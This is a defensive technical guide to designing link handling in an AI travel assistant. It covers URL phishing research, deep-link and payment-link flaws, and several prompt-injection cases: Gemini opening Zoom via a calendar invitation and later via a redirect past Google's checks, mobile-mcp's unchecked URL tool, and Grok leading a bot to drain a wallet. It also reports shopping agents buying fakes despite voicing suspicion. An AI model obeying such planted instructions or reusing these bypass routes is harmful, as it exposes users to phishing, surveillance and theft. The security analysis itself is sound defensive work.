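Most users would probably miss a phishing link even if the app printed the whole host. Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020), in *What is this URL's Destination?*, asked 1,929 people where 23 URLs would lead. Only 8.3% could reliably tell a familiar name in the domain from the same name in a subdomain, and 32.9% always chose the organisation whose name appeared, wherever it was in the URL. The group that used technology most did only slightly better.

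Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, tested 94 people, 86 of whom browsed mainly on mobile devices. Participants correctly identified 93% of genuine URLs but only 40% of disguised ones. Even so, 96% believed their skills and strategies protected them well enough.

Both experiments asked people only to study a URL, so they probably overestimate how well users judge links in practice, where they rarely look that closely. In an e-mail study, *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants hovered over a phishing link to check it in only two cases, and both times they reported the e-mail. Most saw the URL only after the page had opened, and many of them still fell for it. Reynolds and colleagues cite a finding that popular URLs are between 40 and 80 characters long, about as much as a phone's browser can display.

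An app can help users read a URL by showing only its registrable domain, the part that somebody had to register. The table shows the result for several of the disguises that Reynolds and colleagues list, and for a shortened link.

| Disguise | Example | What the app would show | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known name as a subdomain | `https://seaview.example.guest-desk.example/` | `guest-desk.example` | Yes |
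| Known name before an @ sign | `https://seaview.example@guest-desk.example/` | `guest-desk.example` | Yes |
| Known name in the path | `https://guest-desk.example/seaview.example/` | `guest-desk.example` | Yes |
| Letter from another alphabet | `seaview.example` with a Cyrillic "a" | A code beginning `xn--`, if the app shows the encoded form | Yes, because it looks odd |
| Misspelling | `https://seaveiw.example/` | `seaveiw.example` | Barely |
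| Reassuring extra word | `https://secure-seaview.example/` | `secure-seaview.example` | No |
| Shortened link | `https://short.example/k7` | `short.example` | No |

The app can't find the registrable domain by taking the last two parts of the host, because some endings, such as `.co.uk`, have two parts themselves. It needs the Public Suffix List, a shared catalogue of endings under which people can register names. On sites where anyone can publish, the registrable domain doesn't identify who made the page. The fake security check that Huntress found was on Google Sites, so its registrable domain would have been Google's own. For such services the app should show that a stranger made the page, for example with the label "a page built on Google Sites".

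Apps should not make shortened links tappable, and an assistant has little reason to use a shortener. If the app follows a shortened link to find out where it leads, the request may reach the attacker, who can also change the destination afterwards.

People seem to judge links better with a short explanation than with the domain alone. Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021), in *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, had 153 people judge whether URLs were safe. They were right 65% of the time when the display highlighted the domain, 83% with a short report on the URL and 93% with a long one. A chat answer on a phone has room for the short report at most.

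### Label the link with its source

A source label restores some of the context that the summary removed. With a label, the supposed alert about a ChatGPT account in ChatGPhish would have shown that its link came from a GitHub project, which should strike at least some users as strange.

The same label would help the attacker in the Seaview example. The review is on the hotel's own page, so "from seaview.example" would be accurate and make the link look official. The app needs to show the link's source and destination, as in "found on seaview.example, opens guest-desk.example". If it can tell reviews from the rest of the page, it should label them as reviews. Since even invalid references raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, the label should also be plain text, without a tick or a badge.

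The app's code has to write the label that shows a link's source, because a model that copies a planted link can copy a planted source as well. The code can search for the URL in the pages and messages that the model read, and label the link with the one where it appears. If the URL isn't there, the model either invented or altered it, and the app can show it as plain text. Users will then be unable to tap some harmless links, for instance when the model simplifies a long URL, but that seems acceptable.

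### Keep account alerts out of the model's hands

Only the app's own code should display notices about accounts, bookings and security. It should take the data from the company's server and show the notices in a part of the screen where model output never appears. The model's output can include paragraphs, lists and links, but it doesn't need buttons, coloured boxes or HTML.

ChatGPT's previews of HTML pages ran in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the rest of the app. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found that pop-up windows could escape the sandbox and that an attacker could control what appeared in them. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, OpenAI has patched this flaw, which is separate from ChatGPhish.

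A ban on model-drawn alerts would not have stopped ChatGPhish, because Permiso's fake alert was a line of text with some bold type and a link. Blocking phrases such as "new device" wouldn't help much either. The ban removes only the most convincing forgeries, so users still need to be able to see that a link in a plain alert is an outside link.

The fake notice may also ask for something other than a password. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hidden instructions in an article caused BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in AI agent, to produce a summary that led users to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS has since fixed the flaw. The travel assistant should therefore never treat a tap inside an answer as consent.

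### Open outside pages in the browser

By default, an Android WebView opens tapped links in the phone's browser. Developers often override this by attaching a WebViewClient component, which keeps every page inside the app. OWASP's *MASTG-KNOW-0018*, a page on WebViews in its mobile testing guide, calls this the worst-case configuration because any page can then load unless the app checks each URL.

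The travel assistant should use its WebView only for its own pages and open everything else in the system browser. If the product team doesn't want users to leave the app, Android's Custom Tabs can show the page in the user's browser on top of it, and Apple's SFSafariViewController works similarly on iOS.

In the Seaview example, the fake login page would then open under an address bar that shows the attacker's domain. Few users will look at it. Reynolds and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 32% of participants glanced at the address bar, and another in which changing how it highlighted the domain had no significant effect. The browser helps mainly because the user's password manager and passkeys, which check the domain, work normally there. Warnings about known phishing sites make less difference, since Android's WebViews also check pages against Google's list by default from version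 8.1, and a page that the attacker put up that morning probably isn't on the list yet.

### Use stored addresses for known destinations

The stored list that keeps the model from inventing login pages also helps against planted links. When the answer concerns something the app already knows, the app can give the model a short list of named destinations, such as "this booking" or "airline login", and let it choose a name instead of writing a URL. Ordinary code then looks up the address that the developer stored under that name. With such a link, an attacker can at most make the assistant offer the wrong genuine page.

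In the Seaview example, "Confirm your booking" would open the booking screen in the app, and the user would see that there is nothing to confirm. But the attacker could instead get the model to write an ordinary outside link labelled "Parking information" that leads to the same fake login, and the app can't tell from the URL that the page will ask for a password.

The app can also use the list to check links that the model does write. If it has Seaview's address on file, it can warn the user when a link next to the hotel's name leads somewhere else. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes an e-mail system in which a similar warning, that the URL didn't match where the user meant to go, helped up to half of the people who had at first missed the problem. Its designers have not yet adapted it to phones.

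The developer has to compile the list from reliable sources, not from booking messages, because the sender chooses the address in them. This is manageable for airlines and hotel chains, but a family guesthouse will probably be missing from the list. Its guests get an ordinary external link, with the domain, the source and the browser's address bar to help them judge it.

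## Links that make the phone call, message or open another app

Some links can draft a message, start a call or open an app where the user is already signed in. Unlike a fake login page, which collects nothing until the user types something, these links can work without any typing. If the model can open URLs itself, this can happen without a tap.

### What each scheme does

The table shows what normally happens when an app hands such a URL to the operating system.

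| Link | On Android | On iOS | Does the system ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tel:` | Opens the dialler with the number filled in | Offers to call the number | iOS normally asks. On Android the user presses Call, but some codes act at once |
| `sms:` | Opens a draft, including any text in the link | Opens a draft in Messages | Usually not, but the user has to send it |
| `mailto:` | Opens a draft e-mail | Opens a draft e-mail | Usually not, but the user has to send it |
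| `market:` | Opens an app's page in Google Play | Nothing | No, but the user has to tap Install |
| `content:` | Opens data that an app holds, such as a contact | Nothing | No, but Android's permissions limit what opens |
| `intent:` | Describes a whole request, including which app should get it | Nothing | Usually not, but Chrome requires a recent tap |
| An app's own scheme | Opens a screen or action in that app | The same | Android asks if several apps match. Safari asks, other iOS apps may not |
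| Verified `https:` link | Opens the app that the domain's owner approved | The same | No |

Links that only open a draft are the least harmful, because nothing leaves the phone until the user presses Send. A `market:` link doesn't install anything either. In sample code from CodePath, an organisation that teaches programming, it only opens the app's store page.

Android Developers' *Reference of Available Intents* distinguishes two actions for a `tel:` address. DIAL opens the dialler with the number filled in, and CALL places the call and requires the CALL_PHONE permission. Most code that opens links uses a more general action, VIEW, which also stops at the dialler. An assistant without the permission therefore can't start an ordinary call on its own.

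The exception is codes containing `*` or `#`, which control the phone or the user's account with the network. One code shows the phone's serial number. Another forwards incoming calls to a different number, including any calls in which a bank reads out a sign-in code. Some phones act on certain codes as soon as the last character appears in the dialler, before the user presses Call.

Apple blocks these codes in links, and the block has recently become more visible. In an Apple developer forum thread titled *iOS 27*, the maker of a voicemail service reported that links to turn on call forwarding now triggered the warning "Malicious link blocked", with no way to continue. An Apple engineer later replied that iOS 27.1 should solve this. The maker of an app that captions phone calls then found that iOS 27.1 had only changed the warning to "Call Forwarding Link Blocked".

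iOS has been less consistent about showing a prompt before an ordinary call. Gadget Hacks describes a prank link that made iPhones dial the American emergency number repeatedly, causing thousands of false calls in a dozen states. Safari asked before dialling, but the WebViews in apps such as Twitter and Facebook did not. Apple added a prompt for other apps in iOS 10.3, in 2017. A year later a developer asked on the forum, in *Call confirmation dialog reintroduced with iOS 11.4.1?*, why the prompt was missing in iOS 11.4 and back in 11.4.1. Apple's public reference for these schemes is little help because Apple last changed it in September 2017, according to its *Document Revision History* (2017). A developer who relies on the prompt needs to test it on every iOS version the app supports.

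Intent URLs can do the most, because they can name the receiving app, the action and extra data to pass to it. They can also contain a fallback web address that opens if the app is missing, according to Google's Chrome for Developers site. Chrome opens only those parts of an app that the developer has marked as safe to open from a browser, and it won't open them from a script timer without a user gesture. The documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, adds that the browser won't hand `file:` or `content:` links to other apps, open apps from a tab the user can't see, or open an app more than 15 seconds after the user's last action.

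All these limits are in the browser's own code. An assistant that passes a URL straight to Android skips them.

### An "open URL" tool that accepted everything

That happened in mobile-mcp, a program that lets AI agents control a phone connected to a computer, mainly for developing and testing apps. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. One of its tools, `mobile_open_url`, passed any URL the agent supplied to Android to open, without checking the scheme.

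GitHub's *GHSA-5QHV-X9J4-C3VM* (2026), a security advisory from 4 April 2026, warns that a malicious document or website could use prompt injection to make the agent call this tool. The advisory lists five effects:

- running control codes through the dialler, possibly including factory-reset codes on some devices
- starting calls to premium-rate numbers
- drafting text messages in the attacker's words
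- reaching contacts, messages and call logs through `content:` addresses
- opening prompts to install apps

It demonstrates two of them. A Pixel 7a displayed its serial number, and the messaging app opened with a text already written. The claim about premium-rate calls seems too strong for the tool alone, because the VIEW action only opens the dialler. But mobile-mcp also lets the agent tap the screen, so the agent could press Call or Send itself, and requiring a button press would not protect the user.

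GitHub rates the flaw as high severity. NIST's *CVE-2026-35394 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies it as improper authorisation in the handling of a custom URL scheme. Version 0.0.50 permits only `http` and `https` by default. Users can remove this restriction by setting `MOBILEMCP_ALLOW_UNSAFE_URLS=1`, so a reviewer should search a project's configuration for that setting.

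Few ordinary phone users run mobile-mcp, but an app maker can easily introduce the same flaw. Many WebViews can't load schemes such as `tel:`, so developers often add a few lines of code that give the operating system any address the WebView can't load. Those lines have the same effect as the old `mobile_open_url`.

### A calendar invitation that opened Zoom

Google's Gemini assistant had a similar function on Android. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed how a stranger could use it by sending a calendar invitation.

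1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions to Gemini in its title.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. The part of Gemini that handles the calendar, called an agent, returns the titles, including the planted one.
3. The planted text tells Gemini to do nothing until the user says something like "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, which then opens the attacker's URL.

The delay got around one of Google's safeguards. Only Gemini's central model could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the agent that opens URLs. But the calendar agent's output, including the planted instruction, went to the central model, which followed the instruction when the user sent their next message.

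In one test by Nassi and colleagues, Gemini opened the phone's browser on a page the researchers controlled. The page's server could estimate the phone's location from its IP address, and the page started a file download. In another test, Gemini opened Zoom, which joined the researchers' meeting and streamed video from the phone. They got the same result by putting the injected text in the subject line of an e-mail. Attacks that open other apps worked only on Android.

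The URLs in these tests were not obviously suspicious. The Zoom address was an ordinary `https` meeting link, which mobile-mcp's fix would have allowed. The browser test put a web address inside Chrome's own `googlechrome:` scheme, which a filter that blocked only `tel:` and `sms:` would have let through.

Opening apps was one of five types of attack in the paper, which together cover 14 scenarios. The researchers rated the risk of each.

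| Type of attack | Scenarios and their risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Changing Gemini's answers in one conversation | Abusive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Planting something in its long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the agent that read the invitation | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Starting a different agent | Opening the windows of a smart home (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
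| Opening another app | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video through Zoom (critical), leaking meeting titles (very high), leaking e-mails (critical), a worm that e-mails itself to the user's contacts (critical) |

The paper describes no separate tests for phishing, disinformation or the worm, and its claims about them rest on the other tests or on earlier work. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) are rated high or above. The paper gives 73%, perhaps because its table lists the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for e-mail.

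The ratings combine how much harm an attack does with how easy it is. Nearly all the attacks scored as "very likely" because they needed only a laptop, the victim's e-mail address, less than a day's preparation and an everyday request from the user. The likelihood score doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Users can also set Google Calendar to add only invitations from known senders, so some of the attackers' invitations would never arrive.

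Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement on 26 June, Google listed wider use of confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter URL handling and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had run them on their own accounts in the real product.

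The paper also estimates the risk that would remain with a set of defences similar to Google's in place. It argues that an attacker would need great expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and several months to get past them, so no scenario would rate above medium risk.

### The same result from a text message

Within months, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, got past Google's new defences without any such equipment. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published on 3 June, describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant through phone notifications. An attacker can send the planted text through any app that shows incoming messages, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and plain SMS. The attack begins when the user asks Gemini to read the notifications aloud.

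The simplest version needs no link. The planted text makes Gemini read out an invented message from somebody the user knows, such as a manager asking the user to put documents in a particular shared folder. The attacker doesn't need to know any names, because the text can include an instruction to use the first real sender in the notifications. People often have messages read out while driving, when they can't check the screen, so this is probably more convincing than most phishing e-mails.

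Opening apps was harder. Gemini now refused every instruction to wait for a "thanks" and then act. SafeBreach got around this with a trick that made the user's "yes" count as consent to a question the user hadn't noticed. Google had also restricted the URLs that Gemini would open:

- Gemini checked the address against Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous sites, and refused anything unsafe or unknown.
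- It also seemed to refuse addresses with parameters, even on domains that passed the first check.

SafeBreach got past both by using a domain that Safe Browsing considered safe, then redirecting from it to a link in Zoom's own scheme. The phone opened Zoom, joined the meeting and streamed live video without asking the user about the Zoom link.

The domain check failed because it judged only the first address and because, according to SafeBreach, almost any domain that hosts a harmless site for a while is classified as safe. The parameter check failed because the first address needed no parameters, since the server could supply the meeting details in the redirect.

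The researchers used SafeBreach's own domain and set the test phone to contact a local server instead of the real site, which never redirected anyone. The test therefore shows that the redirect worked, but not how long an attacker's new domain would take to earn a safe rating.

SafeBreach says that Gemini followed the redirect. But if Gemini passed the address to Chrome, then Chrome followed the redirect, and Gemini's code may never have seen the Zoom link. This is possible because, according to Chromium's documentation, an address that another app sends to Chrome loads there first but "may redirect out" to an app. The same can happen with any app that opens links in the browser.

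SafeBreach reported the attacks on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had dealt with the planted instructions and the delayed actions. SafeBreach mentions no change to how Gemini handles redirects. If there was none, an attacker who finds wording the classifier misses could use the redirect again.

### A trusted app that opens the attacker's page

The Zoom attacks misused an app that worked as designed. Some apps have flaws that an attacker can exploit through a deep link, and the user can then lose an account rather than a few minutes of privacy.

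Suppose an airline's app accepts links like this one, so that newsletters can open an offer inside the app:

`exampleair://open?page=https://air.example/offers`

The app loads the page in its WebView and sends it the user's token, a string that proves the user has already signed in, so they don't have to log in again. If the app doesn't check the `page` parameter, an attacker can get the travel assistant to write the same link with `https://guest-desk.example/` as the page. The genuine airline app then opens and sends the token to the attacker, who can use the account. Passkeys and password managers don't help because the user never signs in.

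The *Android security checklist* from Oversecured, which makes a security scanner for apps, gives sample code for this flaw and lists the version with no check at all as the most common. Some apps can also leak the token by storing it as a cookie for whatever address they are about to open, and others by giving pages in the WebView a function that returns it.

*DEEPEXPLOITOR*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, measured how common such flaws are using a tool that finds deep links leading to a WebView, tries to get an outside page past the app's checks, and then has the page call the app's sensitive functions. The attack worked on 83 of 402 popular Android apps from Google Play and Huawei's store, about one in five. In 41 apps it could expose private data such as phone numbers and login tokens. In others it could delete files or silently install an app.

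Of the 83 apps, 43 didn't check the address at all and 22 had a faulty check. The other 18 had a list of approved domains, but the list included an unsafe one, such as a site that redirects visitors to any address or a domain whose registration had expired. The true share may be higher than one in five, since the tool can miss flaws, and the figure may not apply to less popular apps or to iPhones.

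The faulty checks follow a few patterns. Here an app means to allow only `air.example`.

| The check | An address that passes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The host is `air.example` | `file://air.example/page` | Nobody checked the scheme, so the WebView may open a local file |
| The host ends with `air.example` | `https://fakeair.example/` | The check needs a dot before the name |
| The address contains `air.example` | `https://guest-desk.example/air.example` | The name can be anywhere |
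| The host, as one parser reads it, is `air.example` | `guest-desk.example://air.example` | The WebView reads the address differently and loads `guest-desk.example` |

Zhang and colleagues found the last pattern in a shopping app with more than 580 million users. The app sent each address to the company's server for approval, but the server and the WebView identified different parts of the address as the host.

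### Which rule stops which attack

The remaining rules belong in the link policy, except the last, which belongs in the app that receives the link. The table shows what the main ones would have done.

| Attack | Allow only `https` | Allow only named actions | Check redirects | Check in the receiving app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mobile-mcp opening `tel:` or `sms:` | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
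| Gemini opening a Zoom meeting link | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Zoom could ask before starting the camera |
| Gemini redirected to Zoom | No effect | Stops it | Stops it if the app sees the redirect | Zoom could ask before starting the camera |
| Outside page inside a custom-scheme link | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Outside page inside a verified link | No effect | Stops it if the model can't choose the page | No effect | Stops it |

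Allowing only named actions works against every attack in the table, but it takes the most work and doesn't cover ordinary web links, which a travel assistant needs.

### Parse the URL once

The link policy should read the address with one strict parser, make every decision from the result and then open an address rebuilt from that result. If it checks one version and opens another, the two can differ, as they did in the shopping app. In Kotlin, the usual language for Android apps, the first step can look like this:

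```kotlin
fun checkedWebUrl(text: String): android.net.Uri? {
    val url = try {
        java.net.URI(text)
    } catch (e: java.net.URISyntaxException) {
        return null
    }
    if (!url.scheme.equals("https", ignoreCase = true)) return null
    if (url.host == null || url.rawUserInfo != null) return null
    return android.net.Uri.parse(url.toASCIIString()).normalizeScheme()
}
```

The function refuses malformed addresses, other schemes and addresses with a user name before the host. It also refuses hosts written in other alphabets unless they are already in their encoded `xn--` form. Oversecured recommends `java.net.URI` for such checks because it rejects backslashes in the host, which Android's own parser misread up to version 7.0. The last line converts the result to the type that Android's intents need and puts the scheme in lower case, because Android, unlike the URL standard,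 treats `HTTPS` and `https` as different schemes.

### Allow schemes by name

URLs that the model writes need no scheme other than `https`. Blocking a list of dangerous schemes doesn't work, because any installed app can add its own, such as `googlechrome:`, and a developer can't know them all.

The rule has to cover every place where the app opens a link, including on pages inside the WebView. Developers should remove any code that passes unknown addresses to the operating system, or make it call the link policy first.

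### Tie each action to one app

Some other schemes are useful, such as one that lets people call their hotel from a travel assistant. For these, the model should choose from a short list of actions, as it does for stored addresses, and ordinary code should build the link. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends tools that each do one specific thing, whereas an "open URL" tool can do many.

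To call the hotel, the model would output the action and the booking. The app would look up the number in the developer's own list, not in the hotel's message. It should then decode the number and reject it if it contains anything except digits and a leading plus sign, which keeps out the control codes. If the number passes, the app would open the dialler with DIAL. The app shouldn't request the CALL_PHONE permission.

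For actions in other apps, the code should specify which app receives the request. On Android, it can put the app's package name (its unique identifier) in the intent so that no other app can respond. iOS has no equivalent for custom schemes, so the action should use a verified link, with the option that opens it only if an approved app is installed.

Without this, a malicious app can claim the same scheme and receive the request. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied nine agents that operate Android phones, some of which start other apps through intents or deep links. One of their 11 attacks sent these launches to a fake app. Every agent was vulnerable to at least some of the 11 attacks, all of which assume that the user has already installed the attacker's app.

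Ordinary web links should open in a Custom Tab or SFSafariViewController, which normally keeps the first page in a browser window, so a tapped link doesn't open an app the user didn't expect.

### Check every redirect

What the developer can do about redirects depends on which program follows them.

When the app or its server fetches a page for the model, the code can turn off automatic redirects and check each new address against the link policy before requesting it. It ends the request if a redirect changes `https` to another scheme or leads to a host the policy doesn't allow. The host check is needed because a redirect can lead to a verified link, which uses `https` too.

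In the app's own WebView, Android calls `shouldOverrideUrlLoading` before following most links and redirects, and iOS offers a similar hook. The developer can refuse non-web schemes there. Oversecured warns that many apps instead use this function to turn any `intent:` address into a real intent, which lets a page open parts of the app not meant for outsiders.

Once a page is open in the browser, the app can't see where it goes next. Checking redirects beforehand isn't enough, because the attacker can change the destination after the check, as with shortened links. A script on the page can also redirect the browser without a server redirect for the check to detect. The app should therefore never open an outside page in the browser unless the user taps, even on a domain with a good record. This would have stopped SafeBreach's attack at the first URL. After a tap, the browser's limits on opening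 apps still apply, and at least the user is looking at the screen.

### Check again in the receiving app

The app that the link opens, which may be the developer's own, should make the last check. It should treat every parameter as untrusted, whoever passed the link on. For the airline app, the safest design is a parameter that holds only a short name, such as `offers`, which the app looks up in its own list of pages.

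If the parameter has to be a full address, the app should check both the scheme and the host against a list of its own domains and send the token only to those. The same check should apply to addresses reached by redirect, since 18 of the apps in Zhang and colleagues' test were compromised through a weakness in a domain they trusted. The company also has to remove domains from the list when it stops using them.

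For apps that turn an incoming address into an intent, Oversecured also advises clearing the fields that name a particular part of an app, so that the link can't choose which part opens. Android Developers' *Intent redirection* describes IntentSanitizer, a ready-made class that accepts only the targets and data types the developer lists. Android 16 adds some protection by default, but apps can opt out of it and phones on earlier versions don't have it.

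A developer can't read the code of another company's app, but can test its links before adding them to the assistant. If a link has a parameter that holds a web address, the developer can replace that address with the address of a harmless test page. If the test page opens inside the app, the link should stay off the list until the company fixes the problem.

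## Links that start a payment

A payment link contains the payee, the amount and usually a note, so people don't have to copy an account number by hand. When the user taps it, a payment app opens with those details filled in and asks for a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. The travel assistant's payment function opens the same kind of link without a tap.

If the payment app requires the approval step, the model can't spend money by itself. But approval only stops a fraudulent payment if the user notices a wrong detail, and someone who has just asked the assistant to pay a hotel expects to see a hotel and a price. They may miss the error and enter their PIN, so the attacker doesn't need to bypass the PIN check.

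### UPI links

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is India's system for instant payments between bank accounts. Its link format comes from NPCI's *UPI Linking Specifications* (2017), a draft by the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the system. A hotel might send this request for 2,400 rupees:

`upi://pay?pa=seaview@examplebank&pn=Seaview%20Hotel&am=2400.00&cu=INR&tn=Booking%20481`

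| Field | What it holds | What an attacker would do |
|---|---|---|
| `pa` | The payee's UPI address, which determines where the money goes | Replace it |
| `pn` | The payee's name, as free text | Keep the hotel's name |
| `am` | The amount | Keep it, or raise it a little |
| `mam` | A minimum amount, which lets the payer edit the amount | Leave it out, so that the amount stays locked |
| `tn` | A note | Copy the booking number |
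| `url` | A web page with the bill | Link to a fake invoice |
| `sign` | A digital signature over the rest of the link | Leave it out, or sign with their own key |

The signature on a payment link proves that the payee made the link, but not that the user owes the payee anything. A merchant signs the link with a secret key, and the payer's app checks it with the matching public key. The app must decline a signed link that someone has altered, and if the signature is missing, it warns that it could not verify the source. But the app finds the public key by looking up the payee address in the link, so an attacker with a merchant account can put in their own address, sign the link properly and pass the check. A valid signature even lets the user skip the app's passcode page.

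The name field in a payment link is less useful to attackers than it was, because since mid-2025 Indian payment apps have had to show the name registered with the bank instead of the one in the link. Payment links have become more common. According to Fintech Primitives' *Enabling of UPI intent options in Token URL for Billdesk*, merchants on Android and desktop could no longer request one-time payments by UPI ID after 28 February 2026 and had to use links or QR codes. On iPhones, Google has merchants start these links with `gpay://`, so a filter that looks only for `upi:` would miss them.

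### Cryptocurrency request links

Corallo (2024), in *BIP 321*, defines the current Bitcoin format, which replaces the older BIP 21:

`bitcoin:ADDRESS?amount=0.003&label=Seaview%20Hotel`

Wallets must not act on a payment link without the user's authorisation. They should ask about each payment, though they may let the user automate the decision. The address is a long string that nobody recognises, and the link's author chooses the label, so an attacker writes the only part of the request that most people can read.

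A Bitcoin payment link can specify the payee in more than one place. Besides the ordinary address, it may include an invoice for Lightning, a faster network built on Bitcoin. A wallet that supports Lightning may pay the invoice and use the address only as a fallback, so a check that compares only the address would miss a payee swapped in the invoice.

Ethereum's format, EIP-681, has a similar trap. In a request for ether, the network's own currency, the payee comes straight after the scheme. In a request for a token, that position holds the address of the token's program, and the payee moves to a parameter:

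`ethereum:TOKEN/transfer?address=PAYEE&uint256=240e6`

For a euro token with six decimal places, `240e6` means 240 euros and `240e7` means 2,400 euros, so wallets should show the amount in the token's own units. The payee can be a registered name, which the wallet may translate into an address at any time before it sends the money, so a name that passed a check may later point to a different address. According to the standard's security notes, changing the recipient or the amount "can be a profitable attack".

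Some payment links contain a second link. A UPI link can include the address of an invoice page, and a Bitcoin link can include a field called `pop`, which holds an address that the wallet opens after the payment to return proof of it. Wallets must refuse web addresses in `pop`, partly because opening one would reveal the payer's IP address.

### Hosted checkout and "pay me" pages

Payment companies also let sellers create a checkout page and share its address, such as `https://checkout.example/c/7k2m9`. The payee and the amount are stored on the payment company's server, so an app can't read them from the URL. "Pay me" pages put the recipient's user name, and sometimes the amount, in the path, as in `https://payme.example/guestdesk/240`.

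An attacker replaces the whole checkout link with one for their own account, rather than editing a field in it. The registrable domain stays the same because all of the payment company's sellers share it, honest or not, so an allowlist that includes that domain allows links from all of them. The user sees a familiar checkout page with the right amount and the business name that the attacker registered.

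### A 240-euro balance

Suppose the travel assistant's user owes the Seaview hotel 240 euros for booking 481. The payment function opens an invented payment app with this link:

`examplepay://send?to=seaview-4471&name=Seaview%20Hotel&amount=240.00&note=Booking%20481`

The attacker sends the user an e-mail claiming that the hotel has moved to a new payment account, `guestdesk-9020`. When the user asks the assistant to pay what they owe, the model reads the booking and the e-mail and writes:

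`examplepay://send?to=guestdesk-9020&name=Seaview%20Hotel&amount=240.00&note=Booking%20481`

The attacker didn't need to know the balance or the booking number, because the model filled in both correctly. If the payment app displays the name from the link, the user sees "Seaview Hotel, 240.00 euros, Booking 481", as expected.

The table compares these links, and one with a false amount, with the booking record.

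| Check | Genuine link | Swapped payee | Amount changed to 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount is 240.00 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Name is "Seaview Hotel" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Note mentions booking 481 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Payee is `seaview-4471` | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |

Only the payee check catches the swap, but an attacker who is the genuine payee would change the amount instead. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false "correction" in the data raises the total, and the agent pays the right person too much. The app therefore has to check both the payee and the amount.

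### What has happened so far

There seems to be no confirmed theft through a payment link written by a model, but attackers have tried to cause one. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes live web pages with hidden text telling AI agents to buy running shoes, donate through a Stripe link or send 5,000 dollars to a PayPal account. Sewani suggests in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that the attacker chose PayPal because models may judge whether a URL looks trustworthy. Neither report mentions a completed payment, and both include the same PayPal page, so the campaigns they describe overlap.

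Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a test of whether a malicious web page could get an AI agent to pay. The page posed as documentation for a software package and presented a three-dollar licence as a routine step, payable through Stripe or in ether. The security company ran the agent in a sandbox without real money and gave it a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. Of 26 models, four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's real wallet had received money, but only in amounts larger than the licence fee, so those payments probably came from something other than this page.

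In the closest real theft, a public post started the payment rather than a link. In May 2026, someone sent a message in Morse code to Grok, the assistant on the social network X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok decoded it into a public post instructing the trading bot Bankrbot to transfer tokens from Grok's own wallet, and Bankrbot did so. The attacker had first given the wallet a digital membership token that raised its permissions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) values the loss at about 150,000 dollars, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about 200,000. The case shows the risk of letting a program treat a model's text as a payment order without a person's approval.

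False shops are better documented. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams* reports that ChatGPT recommended copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer whose own site had closed. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* describes a test by Podqi, a company that looks for brand infringement. More than 18% of AI answers about where to buy a brand drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site, a figure that includes problems other than scams. Perplexity called a fake Stussy shop the official one. Neither article gives a number of victims.

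Experiments with shopping agents suggest that the choice of model strongly affects how often an agent buys a fake listing. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (November 2026) describes 6,156 simulated shopping trips by nine current models. On some trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake with a perfect rating and a price at most a quarter of the others. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 trips, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it in 16% of trips and Claude Haiku in 60%. The models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but bought the fake anyway in 137 of those cases. They could have asked the shopper before buying, but after expressing suspicion they did so only ten times, always about the size of a pair of slippers.

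These agents faced a bad offer but no planted instructions. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, did include planted instructions, which often diverted every payment from the weaker models, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted them. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), Claude Opus and Claude Haiku operated a cryptocurrency wallet on a test network, and both ignored a fake invoice with the attacker's address. The attack that did get past the models relied on fake infrastructure. A simple list of permitted recipients blocked it, but in a scripted version, two checks that used a language model as judge let it pass.

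### Let the model name the order and nothing else

The main rule is that the model may refer to an order but must never supply the payee or the amount. The travel assistant applies this rule as follows.

1. The user asks to pay the Seaview balance.
2. The model calls `pay_balance(booking = "481")`. The function accepts nothing except a booking number.
3. The company's server takes the user's identity from the signed-in session. It checks that the booking belongs to this user and that 240 euros are still due.
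4. The server looks up the hotel's account in the company's own records and creates a request for that account and amount, which works only once.
5. The app passes the request to the payment app, and the user approves it.

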